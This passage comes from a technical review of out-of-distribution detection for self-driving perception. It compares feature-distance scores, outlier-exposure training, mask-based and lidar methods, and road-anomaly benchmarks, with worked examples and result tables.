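and the score is the negative of the smallest distance, −min d_c(x).

The covariance matrix adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features depend on the paint colour and the shape of cars, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the average car by 2 in the colour feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the shape feature instead, the squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, so a difference in shape counts far more in the score than an equal difference in colour.

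The method assumes that each class's features form a single, roughly Gaussian cloud. The standard version also assumes that all classes have the same spread. These assumptions can be badly wrong. In Sun and colleagues' test with ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 87%, which they attribute to the difficulty of estimating distributions for 1,000 classes. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length one, which makes the features fit the assumptions better. In Kim and Yoon's tests, rescaling lowered FPR95 from 63% to 47%.

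A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Developers store the features of the training images, and the monitor measures the distance from a new input to the k-th closest of them:

S(x) = −‖h(x) − h₍ₖ₎‖.

Comparing an input's features with stored examples instead of the class mean helps when a class has several separate groups. If cars seen from the front and cars seen from the side form two clusters, their mean may lie in the empty space between them. An unusual object whose features fall there would be close to the class mean but far from every stored car.

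The main disadvantage is the memory and time it requires. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and at 2,048 numbers per image and four bytes per number, their features fill more than 10 gigabytes. The means and shared covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis score take about 25 megabytes. A segmentation network has separate features for each part of an image, so its list would be even longer. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise the time the search adds to each prediction.

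Pasarkar and Dieng's alternative measures how much a new input would increase the diversity of the features in each class. To reduce computation, they summarise each class by the main direction in which its features point, and an input counts as more novel the further its features point from that direction. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than with its square as for Mahalanobis scores. Pasarkar and Dieng report that the score performs as well when they compute it from 1% of the training data. A small sample would make such a monitor easier to fit into a car, but they tested the score on ordinary photographs, not road scenes.

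### The range each unit took in training

A box abstraction records only the lowest and highest value of each activation. In the version described in *Outside the Box*, developers run the training images of class c through the network and note the minimum lⱼ and maximum uⱼ for every unit j in the layers they want to watch. These limits define a box with as many dimensions as there are units:

B_c = { h : lⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every unit j }.

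If the network assigns class c to a new input but any activation lies outside these limits, the monitor rejects the result. The softmax threshold is a special case of this check in which the predicted class's probability must lie between the threshold and 1, and no other value is limited.

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose two activations always rise together in training, from (0, 0) to (4, 4). The box also contains the point (4, 0), although no training image came near it. To reduce the empty space, the method groups the training images of each class into clusters and gives each cluster its own box. An input passes if it falls inside any of the boxes.

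Unlike the other scores, boxes guarantee that the monitor never rejects an image that developers used to build it. If the boxes are complete, meaning that no further image of a known class could enlarge them, every alarm indicates an input outside the known classes. Developers cannot confirm completeness for road scenes, since they would have to check every possible image of a pedestrian or car. Even complete boxes cannot show that an input inside them is familiar, because an unknown object may fall inside by chance.

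*Outside the Box* tested the method by training networks on some of the classes in a dataset and treating the rest as unknown. One of the four datasets, a set of German traffic signs, had fewer than 1,000 training images per class. This was too few to fill out the boxes, so the experimenters used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%. To test complete boxes, they also included the test set's images of known classes when building them. This removed the false alarms and often barely changed how many unknown images the monitor detected. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

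### Rankings that change with the network

The two tests in the table below used ImageNet as the familiar data. Each cell gives AUROC and FPR95 in per cent. Sun and colleagues tested one ResNet-50. Kim and Yoon averaged the results of a ResNet-50 and two transformers (a newer type of network), Swin-B and ViT-B. Kim and Yoon also used different unfamiliar images, including harder cases, so only the rankings, not the individual figures, can be compared across the columns.

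| Score | ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues | Three networks, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 82.0 / 67.0 | 80.8 / 66.4 |
| ODIN | 85.4 / 56.5 | not tested |
| Energy | 86.2 / 58.4 | 73.6 / 70.2 |
| ReAct with energy | 93.0 / 31.4 | 82.7 / 62.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5 / 87.4 | 80.2 / 62.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | not tested | 83.4 / 63.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | not tested | 87.8 / 47.4 |
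| MahaVar | not tested | 88.6 / 44.7 |

Energy beat softmax on ResNet-50 but did worse on average over the three networks. Two later methods that also reshape activations, SCALE and ASH-S, had the best results on ResNet-50. On Swin-B, SCALE's AUROC dropped to 64% and ASH-S's to 23%, which means that ASH-S usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. A carmaker that replaces its perception network with a newer design therefore cannot assume that the old score will still work.

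MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's own method, extends Mahalanobis++. They observed that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an unfamiliar image tends to be at more similar distances from all of them. The score adds the variance of the distances across classes:

S(x) = −min d_c(x) + α · Var[d₁(x), …, dₙ(x)].

Suppose one input has squared distances of 1, 9 and 9 from three class means, and another has 1, 4 and 5. The ordinary Mahalanobis score is −1 for both. MahaVar adds α times the variance of the squared distances, which is 14.2 for the first input and 2.9 for the second. With α = 0.1, the scores become 0.42 and −0.71. The variance alone is a poor signal, with an AUROC of 60%.

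The gain over Mahalanobis++ is about one point of AUROC on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but only 0.3 points on ViT-B, which has fewer features than ImageNet has classes. Kim and Yoon's theory requires roughly as many features as classes, or more. A driving network with 19 classes would easily meet this condition, but Kim and Yoon did not test one. They also used unfamiliar validation images to help choose α, so the method partly shares ODIN's problem.

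*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about distances between features. Anthony, Liang and colleagues compared 40 methods on medical and industrial images. They trained networks to classify skin lesions using photographs without ink marks or colour charts, then tested whether the methods flagged photographs that contained them. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Researchers usually expect the opposite, that inputs less like the training data are easier to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlooked a person in a gorilla suit.

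To check whether the task caused the effect, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright. They added small squares of varying brightness as the unfamiliar object. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect.

Their explanation follows from the covariance matrix. Colour varies a lot among familiar images, so the Mahalanobis score gives little weight to colour differences, as in the car paint example. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the unfamiliar objects narrowed the gap for several methods, but finding those directions required examples of unfamiliar objects in different colours.

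When the colour no longer resembled the lesions, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 points for methods that use the output or penultimate layer, such as softmax and ReAct. The smaller drop does not make softmax safer in general. Feature-based methods had a higher median AUROC than the others for colour charts unlike the lesions (85% against 57%), but a lower one for ink unlike the lesions (64% against 72%). None of the images showed roads, so it is still unclear whether a driving network would similarly overlook debris that does not look like a road user.

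### Tests on driving images

In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) applied a Mahalanobis score to every pixel of street scenes. They used PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabV3+, all segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. For each class, they collected up to a million training pixels that the network had labelled correctly and computed the mean and covariance of its outputs. The monitor rejected new pixels whose outputs lay too far from the distribution of their predicted class. By their description, the outputs were softmax values, so the distance could not use the common offset.

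They measured error as 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labellers assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. As an example of a safety requirement, they asked for an error of at most 15% while keeping at least 50% of the pixels. The table shows the range over the three networks. Its IoU values are for the networks without the monitor, and AUROC measures how well the distance separated correct from incorrect pixels.

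| Test images | IoU | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, other cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 validation set, Karlsruhe | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | under 1% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | under 1% |

The monitor worked well on KITTI-360, where rejecting 14% of the pixels cut PSPNet's error on the validation set from 27% to 15%. On BDD100K, where the networks made the most mistakes, the monitor was least able to find them. It had to reject nearly all the pixels to reach 15% error, and even the best network could keep half of them only if the permitted error rose to 29%.

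On several datasets, PSPNet's error increased as the monitor became stricter, because the monitor removed correct pixels before incorrect ones. The figures are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds for each image, between the smallest and largest distance in that image. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving.

The results reflect changes of camera and place more than strange objects. Some BDD100K images come from cameras that do not face straight ahead, and A2D2 divides certain classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so reasonable predictions may count as errors. KITTI-360 follows Cityscapes' labelling style, and its images come from a nearby region. Henriksson and colleagues suggest retraining the networks on a mixture of datasets for a fairer comparison.

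Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, tested objects of unknown classes more directly. They cut individual road users and objects out of two driving datasets, KITTI with four classes and nuScenes with ten, and trained a classifier on each. Photographs from ImageNet served as the unfamiliar objects. Besides softmax and a Mahalanobis score, they tried the cosine similarity between an input's logits z and the mean logits μ_c of its predicted class:

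S(x) = (z · μ_c) / (‖z‖ ‖μ_c‖).

This compares the direction of the two lists of logits and ignores their length.

For networks with ordinary training, the cosine score was clearly better than softmax at picking out familiar objects. With familiar objects as the positive class, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 62% to 81% on KITTI and from 65% to 89% on nuScenes. With unfamiliar objects as the positive class, it was slightly better than softmax on nuScenes (83% against 82%) but worse on KITTI (80% against 86%). The Mahalanobis score did much worse than both on this measure. Nitsch and colleagues point out that the unlabelled ImageNet photographs include some cars, which the test counts as unfamiliar even though a good detector should accept them.

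In one example, softmax accepted a Viennese horse-drawn carriage as a car with high confidence, while the cosine score rejected it. The network had already received extra training with artificial unfamiliar images, which shows that a better score can still help after such training. A driving system would also have to find the carriage before classifying it. The test used objects already cropped from the scene, so it doesn't cover cases where a detector draws no box.

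Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, judged whole scenes instead of pixels or objects. They froze a trained DeepLabV3+ segmentation network and added a second decoder, a set of layers that tries to rebuild the camera image from the network's internal activations. The decoder learned from the same kind of images as the network, so it should rebuild unfamiliar scenes less accurately. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

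PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

All the images came from Synthia, a set of computer-generated street scenes. Sämann and Gross trained the network on 2,392 images of dawn and tested it on 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and 13,921 images of other conditions, including fog, rain, winter and night. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so the scores of single images overlapped. Averaging the scores over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely, which gave the reported detection rate of 100%.

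Real roads would be harder. The simulated dawn images have consistent light and the same camera, whereas real ones differ in cloud, glare, road surface and dirt on the lens. That variation would spread out the familiar scores and could make them overlap with the others again. Averaging also works well on Synthia because each sequence stays in one condition. At the dataset's five images per second, 50 images take ten seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres. If the car drove into fog, the average would still include clear images for much of that time. A higher frame rate would probably shorten the delay, as Sämann and Gross suggest, but consecutive frames would then be more alike and add less information. The 1,775 dawn images also yield only 35 separate groups of 50, too few to estimate a low false-alarm rate.

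Averaging over the whole image makes the method unsuitable for detecting small hazards. A tyre in the lane fills few pixels and would hardly change the PSNR, even if the decoder rebuilt it badly. The PSNR was also a poor predictor of segmentation accuracy. Segmentation was much less accurate on unfamiliar images than on the dawn images, but among the unfamiliar images, accuracy fell slightly as the PSNR rose.

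## How are networks trained to mark unknown objects on the road?

Scores for single pixels can locate an object as small as a tyre, but the network that produces them was not trained to separate tyres from asphalt. Several groups have therefore changed the training or the architecture so that the network produces a separate signal for unknown objects. These methods generally score higher than post hoc ones on road tests. However, many of them need sample outliers, and a network may learn to recognise those samples without getting better at recognising other unknown objects.

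### Outlier exposure and entropy maximisation

Outlier exposure adds objects from outside the known classes to the training data. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes the original version, whose loss (the number that training reduces) is meant to keep the network accurate on its normal task and give it low confidence on the added objects.

Robin Chan and two co-authors adapted the idea to segmentation by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a pixel's probability is spread over the classes:

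H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n classes have equal shares. The loss is

L = (1 − λ) · mean_in[−log p_y] + λ · mean_out[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n].

The first mean, taken over ordinary pixels, is the usual training loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class y a higher probability. The second mean, taken over outlier pixels, is lowest when every class has probability 1/n, which is also when entropy is highest. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. After training, the entropy of each pixel is its anomaly score. Chan's version then runs a second classifier on each flagged region to remove likely false alarms.

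### A pasted suitcase in one training step

The outliers often come from COCO or ADE20K, two large collections of labelled everyday photographs. Suppose developers cut a suitcase out of a COCO photograph and paste it onto the road in a Cityscapes image. They mark the suitcase's pixels as outliers and keep the original labels everywhere else. For simplicity, suppose also that the network has only three classes and at first classifies the suitcase as road.

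| One suitcase pixel | Road | Car | Person | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before the step | 4 | 1 | 1 | |
| Probabilities before | 91% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.37 |
| Gradient of the outlier term | +0.58 | −0.29 | −0.29 | |
| Logits after the step | 3.42 | 1.29 | 1.29 | |
| Probabilities after | 81% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 0.62 |

For an outlier pixel, the gradient for class i is pᵢ − 1/n. Training moves against the gradient, so the road logit falls and the other two rise. The table shows a full step applied directly to the logits, whereas real training changes the weights that produce them, in much smaller steps. After many repetitions, the entropy approaches its maximum of 1.10.

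A pixel of real asphalt beside the suitcase may start with the same logits, but the first term of the loss raises its road logit. Both corrections act on the same weights, so the network has to learn a feature that distinguishes the suitcase from the asphalt. That feature could be the shape of a solid object on a flat surface, or it could be the hard edge or mismatched light left by cutting and pasting. The loss is equally low in either case, but a network that relied on the edge would miss a real suitcase.

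### Outliers for object detectors

Outlier exposure has to work differently in an object detector, which scores only the objects it draws boxes around. Ordinary training makes this worse by treating every unlabelled object as background, which teaches the detector to ignore it. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) introduces SynOE-OD, a method that gives the detector an extra class for unknown objects and trains it to draw boxes around them, as it does around cars.

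ChatGPT, when asked for objects that would be unusual in a street, listed 90 types. The image generator Stable Diffusion then paints such an object over a road user or onto an empty patch of road, which avoids the hard edges of a cutout. Generators do not always follow instructions, so a second model, Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, checks the result. Suppose the generator has to replace a car with a penguin. If the checker finds a penguin, the penguin's box becomes a training target for the unknown class. If it finds a car, the generator has redrawn the car, and the software restores the original image and label. If it finds neither, the software discards the box.

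The main training set had 15,604 artificial outliers and 82,197 known objects in 10,702 images. A check of the labels found 1,307 cases where the generator had replaced one car with another, and restoring these raised the detector's AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

### Regions that no class claims

A softmax layer has to divide all the probability among the known classes. Mask2Former, a newer segmentation architecture, avoids this restriction by proposing a set of masks and classifying each mask as a whole. Mask i gives every pixel a membership mᵢ between 0 and 1, and has probabilities pᵢ(k) for the known classes and for an additional "no object" class. The support for class k at a pixel is

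q_k = p₁(k)·m₁ + p₂(k)·m₂ + … .

A method called RbA, for "rejected by all", adds up this support and reverses the sign:

RbA = −[tanh(q₁) + … + tanh(q_K)].

The tanh function keeps any one class from contributing more than 1. For example, an asphalt pixel might have membership 0.98 in a mask that the network classifies as road with probability 0.97. The support for road is then 0.95 and the score is −0.74. A suitcase pixel might have membership 0.1 in the same road mask and 0.9 in a second mask, which the network classifies as car with probability 0.05 and as "no object" with almost all the remaining probability. Its score is higher, at −0.14, because no known class has strong support at that pixel.

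RbA works without sample outliers, though fine-tuning on them improves it. Two related methods, EAM and UNO, also combine evidence from whole masks, and UNO trains a separate output for outliers. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that such scores do not transfer easily to other architectures. All three methods used a version of the network with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

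### Reconstructing the scene

Reconstruction methods use the segmentation network's mistakes to find unknown objects. If the network labels the suitcase as road, an image generator that works only from the label map will draw asphalt there. A second network compares the generated image with the camera image and marks the difference. But the generator also gets harmless details wrong, such as the colour of a car. Zhao and colleagues note that a change in brightness can greatly alter the pixels without changing the meaning.

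JSR-Net reduces the problem by learning to reconstruct only the road surface. Its successor, DaCUP, also tries to fill in each suspicious patch from its surroundings. If the filled-in patch matches the original, as it may for a tar stain, the patch is probably part of the road. A suitcase is harder to predict from the asphalt around it. These methods need no photographs of unknown objects, but they are slow because they run several networks in sequence.

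### Comparing objects with text

Models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions, and represent a picture and a matching description with similar lists of numbers. In *ALOOD*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) use CLIP's text half to check objects that a lidar detector has already found. They leave the detector unchanged and train a small additional network to convert the detector's features for each known object into the list of numbers that CLIP gives a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian." Many of the sentences also state the object's position, size and orientation, which gives the network more varied examples.

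In the car, the monitor compares the converted features v with a stored list t_k for each known class. The score is the highest cosine similarity, multiplied by the length of v:

S = ‖v‖ · max_k [v · t_k / (‖v‖ ‖t_k‖)].

The length cancels, so the score is the largest projection of v onto a class direction. A deer should match none of the sentences well, so the monitor needs no description of a deer and no sample outliers, and it does not need to run CLIP while the car is driving.

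Kösel and colleagues tested ALOOD on nuScenes, treating nine classes that the detector had not learned as unknown. They measured FPR95, here the share of unknown objects accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. They compared ALOOD with their earlier method, which trains on artificial outliers made by stretching or shrinking known objects. With a detector that divides space into small cubes, both methods had an FPR95 of about 37%. With one that divides it into columns, ALOOD had 39% and the stretching method 67%, worse than plain softmax at 46%. Training on stretched or shrunken objects was evidently less dependable. ALOOD still accepted more than a third of the unknown objects with either detector, and like other methods that score boxes, it cannot recover an object that the detector missed.

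For cameras, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) combines language features with Mask2Anomaly, another Mask2Former method. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images, AP was 6.4 points higher than with Mask2Anomaly alone. On the older RoadAnomaly set, FPR95 fell only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.9%.

### What the road tests count as unknown

The tests differ in what they treat as unknown and in how much of the scene they score. *Fishyscapes* (Blum, 2019) combines real photographs of road hazards with Cityscapes images that have objects pasted in. Chan and colleagues built SegmentMeIfYouCan because earlier datasets were either synthetic or inconsistently labelled. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a collection from Indian roads with far more traffic and clutter. *Spotting the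 Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) labels unexpected objects in three-dimensional lidar scans.

| Test | What counts as unknown | Area and size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Small obstacles on the road; a filtered version leaves out Cityscapes classes | Road only; 1,043 images in the filtered version |
| Fishyscapes Static | Animals and household items pasted into Cityscapes images | Road and surroundings; 1,000 images |
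| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | LostAndFound objects outside the Cityscapes classes | Road and surroundings; 275 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes, anywhere in view | Whole scene; 100 images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Objects lying or standing on the road | Road only; 327 images |
| ISSU | Objects outside the Cityscapes classes, on the road or within 2 metres of it | Whole scene or road only; 980 photographs and 1,140 video frames |
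| STU | Road hazards, both accidental and deliberately placed, such as chairs and surfboards | Lidar points and whole objects; 51 drives |

Deciding which objects to label as unknown takes judgement. ISSU's annotators marked traffic cones, deep potholes and fruit from roadside stalls as unknown. Auto-rickshaws have no Cityscapes class either, but they are so common in India that the annotators excluded them from scoring.

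All these tests measure performance on single pixels or lidar points, usually with AP and FPR95. Such measures favour large objects, because a cow fills many more pixels than a brick. Several tests therefore also score connected regions. A real object counts as found if a predicted region overlaps it sufficiently, and a predicted region that mostly misses real objects is a false alarm. The F1 score is

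F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of objects found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of objects missed. A detector that finds eight of ten objects and raises two false alarms scores 80%. SegmentMeIfYouCan averages F1 over several overlap requirements.

ISSU also measures how flagging unknown objects affects the segmentation of known classes. Its open-set IoU is the usual IoU for the known classes, with a penalty for known pixels that the detector flags and unknown pixels that it misses. *OoDIS* (2024) extends existing road-anomaly tests to individual objects and bounding boxes, so it can also evaluate object detectors.

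### Camera results and the case against sample outliers

Shoeb and colleagues compiled results for SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles and the filtered LostAndFound. Each cell in the table gives AP, FPR95 and F1 in per cent. PixOOD trains on no outliers. It takes features from a large pretrained network and models how they vary within each known class. LR takes features from a general-purpose segmentation model and compares the likelihoods of known and outlier features.

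| Method | Sample outliers | SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.3 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 10.3 |
| Image resynthesis | no | 37.7 / 4.7 / 8.4 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 19.2 |
| DaCUP | no | 81.5 / 1.1 / 46.0 | 81.4 / 7.4 / 51.1 |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 | 85.1 / 4.5 / 44.4 |
| Entropy maximisation | yes | 85.1 / 0.8 / 48.5 | 77.9 / 9.7 / 49.9 |
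| RbA | yes | 95.1 / 0.1 / 57.4 | 79.3 / 22.6 / 59.3 |
| LR | yes | 92.0 / 0.2 / 78.4 | 83.7 / 100 / 72.6 |

In this 2025 comparison, RbA had the highest AP on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles, and PixOOD had the highest on LostAndFound. LR had the highest F1 in both tests, but on LostAndFound it had to flag the entire road to find the last few obstacle pixels (an FPR95 of 100%).

The results do not show what the networks learned from the outliers. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the sample objects, and ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution once the network has trained on it. They left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its pasted test objects resemble the pasted training objects. A network that had learned to spot pasting would do well on it.

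LostAndFound allows a fairer check because its obstacles really stood on the road, so a network cannot find them by looking for pasted edges. Shoeb and colleagues gave two networks the same pretrained encoder and scored both by entropy. Training one with outliers raised AP on LostAndFound from 37% to 85% and cut FPR95 from 15% to 1%. The network probably learned to recognise objects on a road in general, which is useful for lost cargo but may not help with a flood or a collapsed carriageway. Training with outliers does not guarantee good results, since PEBAL also uses them and reached an AP of only 5% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacles.

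Ilyas and colleagues tested the objection more directly. Of their 90 outlier types, 20 also appear in the test sets. They trained without those 20 and, for comparison, without 20 others instead. The table gives AP for two of their detectors, averaged over strict and lenient overlap requirements.

| Training outliers | RoadObstacle, ResNet-50 | LostAndFound, ResNet-50 | LostAndFound, Grounding DINO |
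|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 types | 48.7 | 32.0 | 29.2 |
| Without 20 types found in the tests | 47.2 | 30.5 | 25.6 |
| Without 20 other types | 48.3 | 31.5 | 25.1 |

Variety seems to matter more than a match with the test objects. For ResNet-50, the difference between removing the types that appear in the tests and removing the others was about one point, and Grounding DINO did slightly worse without the irrelevant types. If the detectors had merely memorised the samples, removing the types in the tests should have hurt far more. All 90 types are compact objects such as household items and animals, so the experiment does not cover other kinds of hazard.

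On the *OoDIS* tests, the best SynOE-OD detectors reached an AP of 57.6% on RoadObstacle, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. The best earlier method, which uses text prompts with Grounding DINO and trains on no outliers, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%. In a separate count on RoadObstacle, a SynOE-OD detector found 474 of 557 objects but also drew 471 false boxes. A detector trained without the artificial outliers found only 142 objects, even when every box it drew counted as an alarm.

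Training on outliers also reduces accuracy on known objects. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, entropy maximisation lowered the average IoU by 1.6 points and RbA lowered it by 2.5. SynOE-OD's AP fell by 2.0 points on average but by 3.5 on bicycles. Bicycles are rare in the training images, and the generator sometimes painted over them. Buses are also rare, but the generator never painted over them, and AP on buses fell by only 0.7 points. Using a quarter of the artificial outliers preserved nearly all the accuracy on known objects and most of the gain on unknown ones.

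Another remedy is to freeze the original network and train a separate module for unknown objects, which leaves performance on the known classes unchanged. Zhao and colleagues object that the two outputs can then contradict each other, for instance when the module flags a region that the segmentation labels only as road, and the planning software has to choose which output to use.

### Small objects, distant objects and other cameras

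A box 30 centimetres wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, appears about 12 pixels wide at 50 metres and 6 at 100 metres, where it fills about 36 pixels. A car at 100 km/h would cover those 100 metres in 3.6 seconds. The usual tests are of little use for judging detection of objects this small, because SegmentMeIfYouCan discards predicted regions of fewer than 50 pixels when it scores whole objects, and ISSU ignores unknown objects smaller than 7 by 7 pixels.

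Performance is already poor just above that limit. Laskar and colleagues sorted ISSU's unknown objects into four size groups and calculated an F1 score for each, as a percentage. The networks in the table were trained on images of Indian roads and tested on photographs from the same collection.

| Method | Smallest | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, no outliers | 22.4 | 43.6 | 51.2 | 20.3 |
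| EAM, with outliers | 17.2 | 39.7 | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| RbA, with outliers | 11.9 | 32.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 |

PixOOD evaluates small patches of the image separately and often fails to mark all of a very large object. The mask-based methods are better at recognising whole objects but miss more of the small ones. Detecting small objects matters most on fast roads, because a distant obstacle looks small in the image while there is still room to brake.

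ISSU also shows how results change with a different camera or country. Its photographs come from good cameras and its video frames from a cheap dashcam. Each cell in the next table gives AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Method and scored area | Indian training, photographs | Indian training, dashcam | Cityscapes training, photographs | Cityscapes training, dashcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA with outliers, whole scene | 79.1 / 3.9 | 37.7 / 29.4 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 24.6 / 91.6 |
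| PixOOD, whole scene | 20.3 / 39.4 | 6.2 / 56.5 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 80.7 |
| RbA with outliers, road only | 95.8 / 1.7 | 57.2 / 33.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 | 37.9 / 87.9 |
| PixOOD, road only | 93.1 / 4.3 | 83.1 / 10.1 | 92.3 / 5.1 | 84.3 / 10.8 |

RbA was excellent on familiar roads and cameras, and much worse when either changed. PixOOD flagged too many harmless pixels beside the road to be useful there, but on the road itself its performance barely dropped with the move to India and dropped only moderately with the dashcam. A monitor that has to watch only the lane ahead can therefore do without sample outliers, if something else reliably identifies the road. An error in the road's outline could make the monitor miss an obstacle.

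Training in one country and testing in another reduces accuracy more when the detection threshold is set to catch nearly all unknown pixels. UNO, trained on Indian roads, had an IoU of 73.7% on the known classes, and its open-set IoU was 68.4% with a threshold that caught 95% of unknown pixels. When it was trained on Cityscapes instead, its IoU on the known classes was 68.1%, but its open-set IoU was only 12.0% because it marked most of the known scene as unknown. Poor light had a similar effect on some methods. RbA's FPR95 on the photographs rose from 3% by day to 74% at night, at dawn and in rain or fog, although its AP fell by only four points.

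A carmaker could train on images from its own cameras and the places where it operates, and Ilyas and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. LostAndFound and Cityscapes use the same camera set-up, and adding Cityscapes images to the training data raised AP on LostAndFound by 3.3 points for one detector and 4.3 for another. A third, smaller detector lost 1.3 points. Adding a more varied American dataset as well raised each detector's AP by a further 0.7 to 1.2 points.

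A carmaker also has to choose a threshold before the car leaves the factory. AP averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't require this choice. SegmentMeIfYouCan calculates its F1 score at the single threshold that works best on the labelled test pixels. Shoeb and colleagues object that this hides how sensitive some methods are to the threshold, and that developers will rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to find the best one.

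### Unknown objects in lidar scans

Lidar works in the dark and measures shape directly, but its points are sparse. A suitcase cut from a photograph can't be pasted into a lidar scan because it has no three-dimensional shape. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead create training outliers by altering lidar points on the road. Their software picks a patch of road and covers it with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern common in computer graphics. It raises the points where the noise is highest, keeps the largest connected bump and labels it as unknown. Each bump has a new shape and belongs to no type of object.

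The network gets a second set of outputs for unknown points, next to the logits for the known classes. The basic score is

S = log[(A + B) / A],

where A is the sum of the exponentials of the known logits and B the same sum for the additional ones. If A is 100 and B is 1, the score is 0.01. If A is 1 and B is 9, it is 2.3. The method then multiplies S by a weight of at least 1, which a small network computes from the point's logits and a learned table of how each class usually behaves. This is the "neural distribution prior" of the title. It compensates for the fact that road and building points vastly outnumber those of bicycles, so that a fixed score works well for common classes and poorly for rare ones.

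On the STU test set, the method reached an AP of 61.31% for single points. The best earlier method in the comparison, an ensemble of networks, reached 5.17%. FPR95 fell from 58% to 3.3%. The comparison omits Relative Energy Learning, a 2025 lidar method by five of the same researchers that also trains on artificial outliers. The nearly twelvefold gain in AP is therefore over methods that mostly had no such training.

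The improvement is smaller for whole objects. The new method recovered 25.6% of the unknown objects, about the same as the 26.1% recovered by a simple score based on the largest logit, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Panoptic quality, which combines detection with accuracy of outline, rose from 8.8% to 25.0%.

Li and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that training on sample outliers can make a network worse at detecting unknown objects. Driving datasets contain leftover points that belong to no training class, mainly from rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and developers often use these as outliers. On STU's validation set, a network trained on the leftover points alone had an AP of 2.1%, while one trained on bumps alone had 67.1%. Giving the two equal treatment in training reduced AP to 11.0%, so adding the leftover points removed most of the benefit of the bumps.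 The full method reached 74.2% by training the network to give leftover points a score of only 0.9, not 1, and not pushing the score higher once it reached that level. Accuracy on the known classes was almost unchanged, whereas treating the leftover points as an ordinary class had roughly halved it.

These figures come from a narrow test. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* criticises the only public dataset of its kind for having simple scenes, few unknown objects and a sensor whose resolution differs greatly from that of other lidar datasets. The paper supplements that dataset with busier scenes, but these combine real scans with synthetic objects.

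## Can one monitor catch both hardware faults and unfamiliar input?

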